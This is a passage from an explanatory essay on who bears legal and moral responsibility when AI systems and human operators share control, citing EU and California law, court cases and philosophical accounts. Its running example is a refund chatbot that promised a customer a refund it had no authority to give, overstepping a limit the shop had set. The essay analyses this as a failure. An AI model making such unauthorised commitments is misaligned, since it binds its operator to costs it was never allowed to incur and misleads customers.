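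The ban only stops defendants from arguing that the software itself is the party at fault. They can still contest causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or show that someone else was at fault. A deployer could therefore blame its model supplier for a faulty model, or a contractor for a bad instruction. The law also does not make a deployer automatically liable, since the person suing still has to prove their case.

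The legislature was acting early, as the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had won with this defence. Its only example of an attempt was Moffatt. It quoted the phrase about a separate legal entity as the airline's own words, but the phrase was Rivers's summary of the airline's position. Two business groups objected that the bill might exclude all evidence about an AI system, including evidence of other people's fault. Amendments in September 2025 dealt with most of that concern.

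An operator who is sued personally might still have trouble, because the ban covers anyone who "used" the AI. Suppose a remote worker hands control back to the car, which then hits a fence. The worker should be able to use the hand-back as evidence that they did not cause the crash, but should avoid arguing that the car acted autonomously. The law is new, and courts may have to decide how much this difference in wording matters.

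### Duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control, normally for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

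These articles have little bearing on the two most familiar examples of shared control, because an ordinary refund chat is not a high-risk use and cars come mainly under separate vehicle-approval law. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't mention takeovers or hand-backs. It does require systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits to record who verified the results, which is close to an approver field. Extending that requirement to hiring and lending would be a modest change that would help applicants find out whether a person had reviewed their case.

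### Evidence that a company withholds

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives companies a stronger reason to disclose the evidence they have. It covers products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If someone claiming compensation makes a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

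Under the directive, a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim by pointing to someone else's mistake. If a household robot injures someone because of a software defect and a remote operator's clumsy correction, the victim can recover everything from the manufacturer without waiting for the injury to be attributed. Attribution still matters because the manufacturer may then pursue the operator's employer. The directive covers injury and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses such as an unpaid refund.

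It also has a gap when logs are missing. Defendants have to disclose only evidence at their disposal. A company that deletes its logs after six months may have nothing left to disclose when a claim arrives two years later, and it isn't clear that the presumption for withheld evidence would apply. The presumption for excessive difficulty might apply, but the claimant would have to show more. The gap would close if the law treated evidence that a company should have kept but didn't as evidence it withheld.

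The European Commission proposed comparable presumptions for negligence claims over AI but withdrew the proposal in 2025. Outside product liability, claimants depend on national law. Many courts can draw an adverse inference, meaning they assume missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to provide it. The Civil Resolution Tribunal drew one against Air Canada over the price of a bereavement fare. The airline could easily have proved the fare but gave no figure, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of $380.

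### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

In European data-protection law, a person's part in a decision can determine whether the decision was lawful. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws, but people usually still have a right to have a person review the case.

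A human signature alone does not exempt a decision from this rule. Under guidance from the EU's data-protection authorities, the reviewer must consider the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber's dismissal of drivers whom its software had flagged for fraud, and found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic. A doctor who signed denials as quickly as Cigna's critics allege would probably not meet this standard.

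In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The EU's rule on automated decisions may therefore apply to the agency even when a person at the bank makes the final decision. Investigators should ask how often reviewers departed from the score, and record the answer for each organisation in the chain, because the company that calculates a score may never see what the next one does with it. Britain has since rewritten its version of the rule around what is at least the right question, whether there was "meaningful human involvement".

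### The responsibility gap

Under all these laws somebody has to pay, but philosophers have asked whether anybody deserves the blame. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines open a "responsibility gap". We can fairly hold people responsible only for what they can control, which requires some ability to predict it. Neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that keeps learning can predict what it will do, so for some of its actions, nobody is responsible. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines or accept the gap.

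The best reply is that people can foresee that a system will be unpredictable. Nobody at the shop could have predicted the exact words of reply 10, but anyone who connects a language model to customers should know that it sometimes makes promises it shouldn't. Similarly, the owner of a bad-tempered dog can foresee that it might bite someone without knowing whom. Whether to run that risk and how to limit it are ordinary human decisions.

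This reply works well for the refund chat, but less well when the risk was reasonable. Suppose the shop had tagged every message, tested the model thoroughly and held any message that mentioned refunds for approval, but a rare fault still let one promise through. It would be odd to blame anyone, but the shop should still pay compensation because it profits from the software.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more demanding account in 2018, in which a system is under "meaningful human control" if it meets two conditions. The first, tracking, is that its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it. The second, tracing, is that what it does can be traced to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it. Holding the controls is neither sufficient nor necessary for meaningful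 control. A doctor who signs denials without reading them has the final say but lacks meaningful control, while a well-designed lift is under meaningful control even though nobody operates it.

The refund chat fails the first condition, because the shop had a reason for leaving refunds to staff and the model did not respond to it. It probably fails the second as well, if the engineer who stored every message under the same label didn't realise how the model would read them. One objection is that the customer wants the money, the shop wants to limit its costs, and the theory doesn't specify whose reasons the system should track when they conflict. A defender could answer that law and company policy should decide this, and that any control system needs someone to settle its goals. A harder problem is that the theory describes a well-run system better than a failed one. When nobody had the required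 understanding, the shop can use the theory to work out what to fix, but not to decide whom to blame.

Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite mistake, blaming someone too easily. In work published in 2019, Elish argued that a human operator can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its maker. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which crews had confusing information when they had to take over from complicated automation.

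Vasquez's conviction fits this pattern but also shows the best objection to it. The person nearest to the crash was prosecuted, while the company that had disabled emergency braking was not. Yet Vasquez was watching a screen instead of the road. An operator can be both careless and a scapegoat, and a theory that excuses all operators would also excuse those who ignore clear duties. The useful test is what the operator could have done with the time, information and authority available. Under that test, Vasquez would still be to blame, though Uber would bear a large share of the responsibility.

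### Who loses when the log is missing

When the records can't show who acted, a court or manager needs a default rule for deciding who is responsible. They could hold the deployer responsible, or the last person known to have been in control, or nobody. Each of these rules changes what people do before anything goes wrong.

Presuming the deployer responsible when the log is missing gives the right party a reason to keep good logs, since the deployer chooses the software, pays for storage and decides how long records last. This may be unfair when a disk fails despite reasonable care, so the deployer should be able to rebut the presumption with outside evidence, such as the model host's records. The presumption can also cost the deployer too little to discourage it from losing records. If the shop would lose £280 without a log, but the log would show that managers had known about the faulty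 labels for months and expose the shop to a £50,000 fine, the shop does better by losing the log. The presumption therefore has to come with a separate penalty for failing to keep records, large enough to remove that incentive.

Blaming the last person in control makes some sense for drivers, who were there and may be the only people who can explain what happened. Britain's burden of proof for users-in-charge has a similar effect. Blaming the last person is a bad rule for remote staff and chat workers, because the employer controls the log and benefits whenever a hand-back is missing from it. The rule also discourages people from helping. A remote worker who sees a robotaxi rolling towards a barrier might hesitate to take over if they would be blamed by default for whatever happens next.

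Blaming nobody is the right rule for punishment. An employee shouldn't be fired, or a driver jailed, because a file is missing. It would be the worst of the three rules for compensation, because a deployer that kept no records would never have to pay.

The default should therefore depend on what is at stake. The deployer should pay compensation by default, but nobody should face discipline or criminal charges until there is evidence against them in particular. Safety statistics should count the unresolved cases separately and give a range, from the figure with none of them assigned to the software to the figure with all of them.

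Suppose the backup of the refund chat's log had also failed, so nobody could recover entry 51, which recorded the hand-back. The model host's records would still show that the AI system wrote reply 10, but an employee might have approved the reply.

| Default | Customer | Employee | What the shop learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the deployer | Can hold the shop to the promise | Safe without further evidence | Keep better logs |
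| Blame the last person in control | Might have to pursue the employee | Takes the blame for a promise they did not make | A missing hand-back saves money |
| Blame nobody | Gets nothing beyond their ordinary rights | Safe | Logs only create liability |

The first row gives the fairest result here, but it doesn't show whether anyone approved reply 10. When the shop tries to recover the £280, the chat-software supplier can argue that an employee may have read the promise and pressed send. Without entry 51, the shop can't prove that nobody did.
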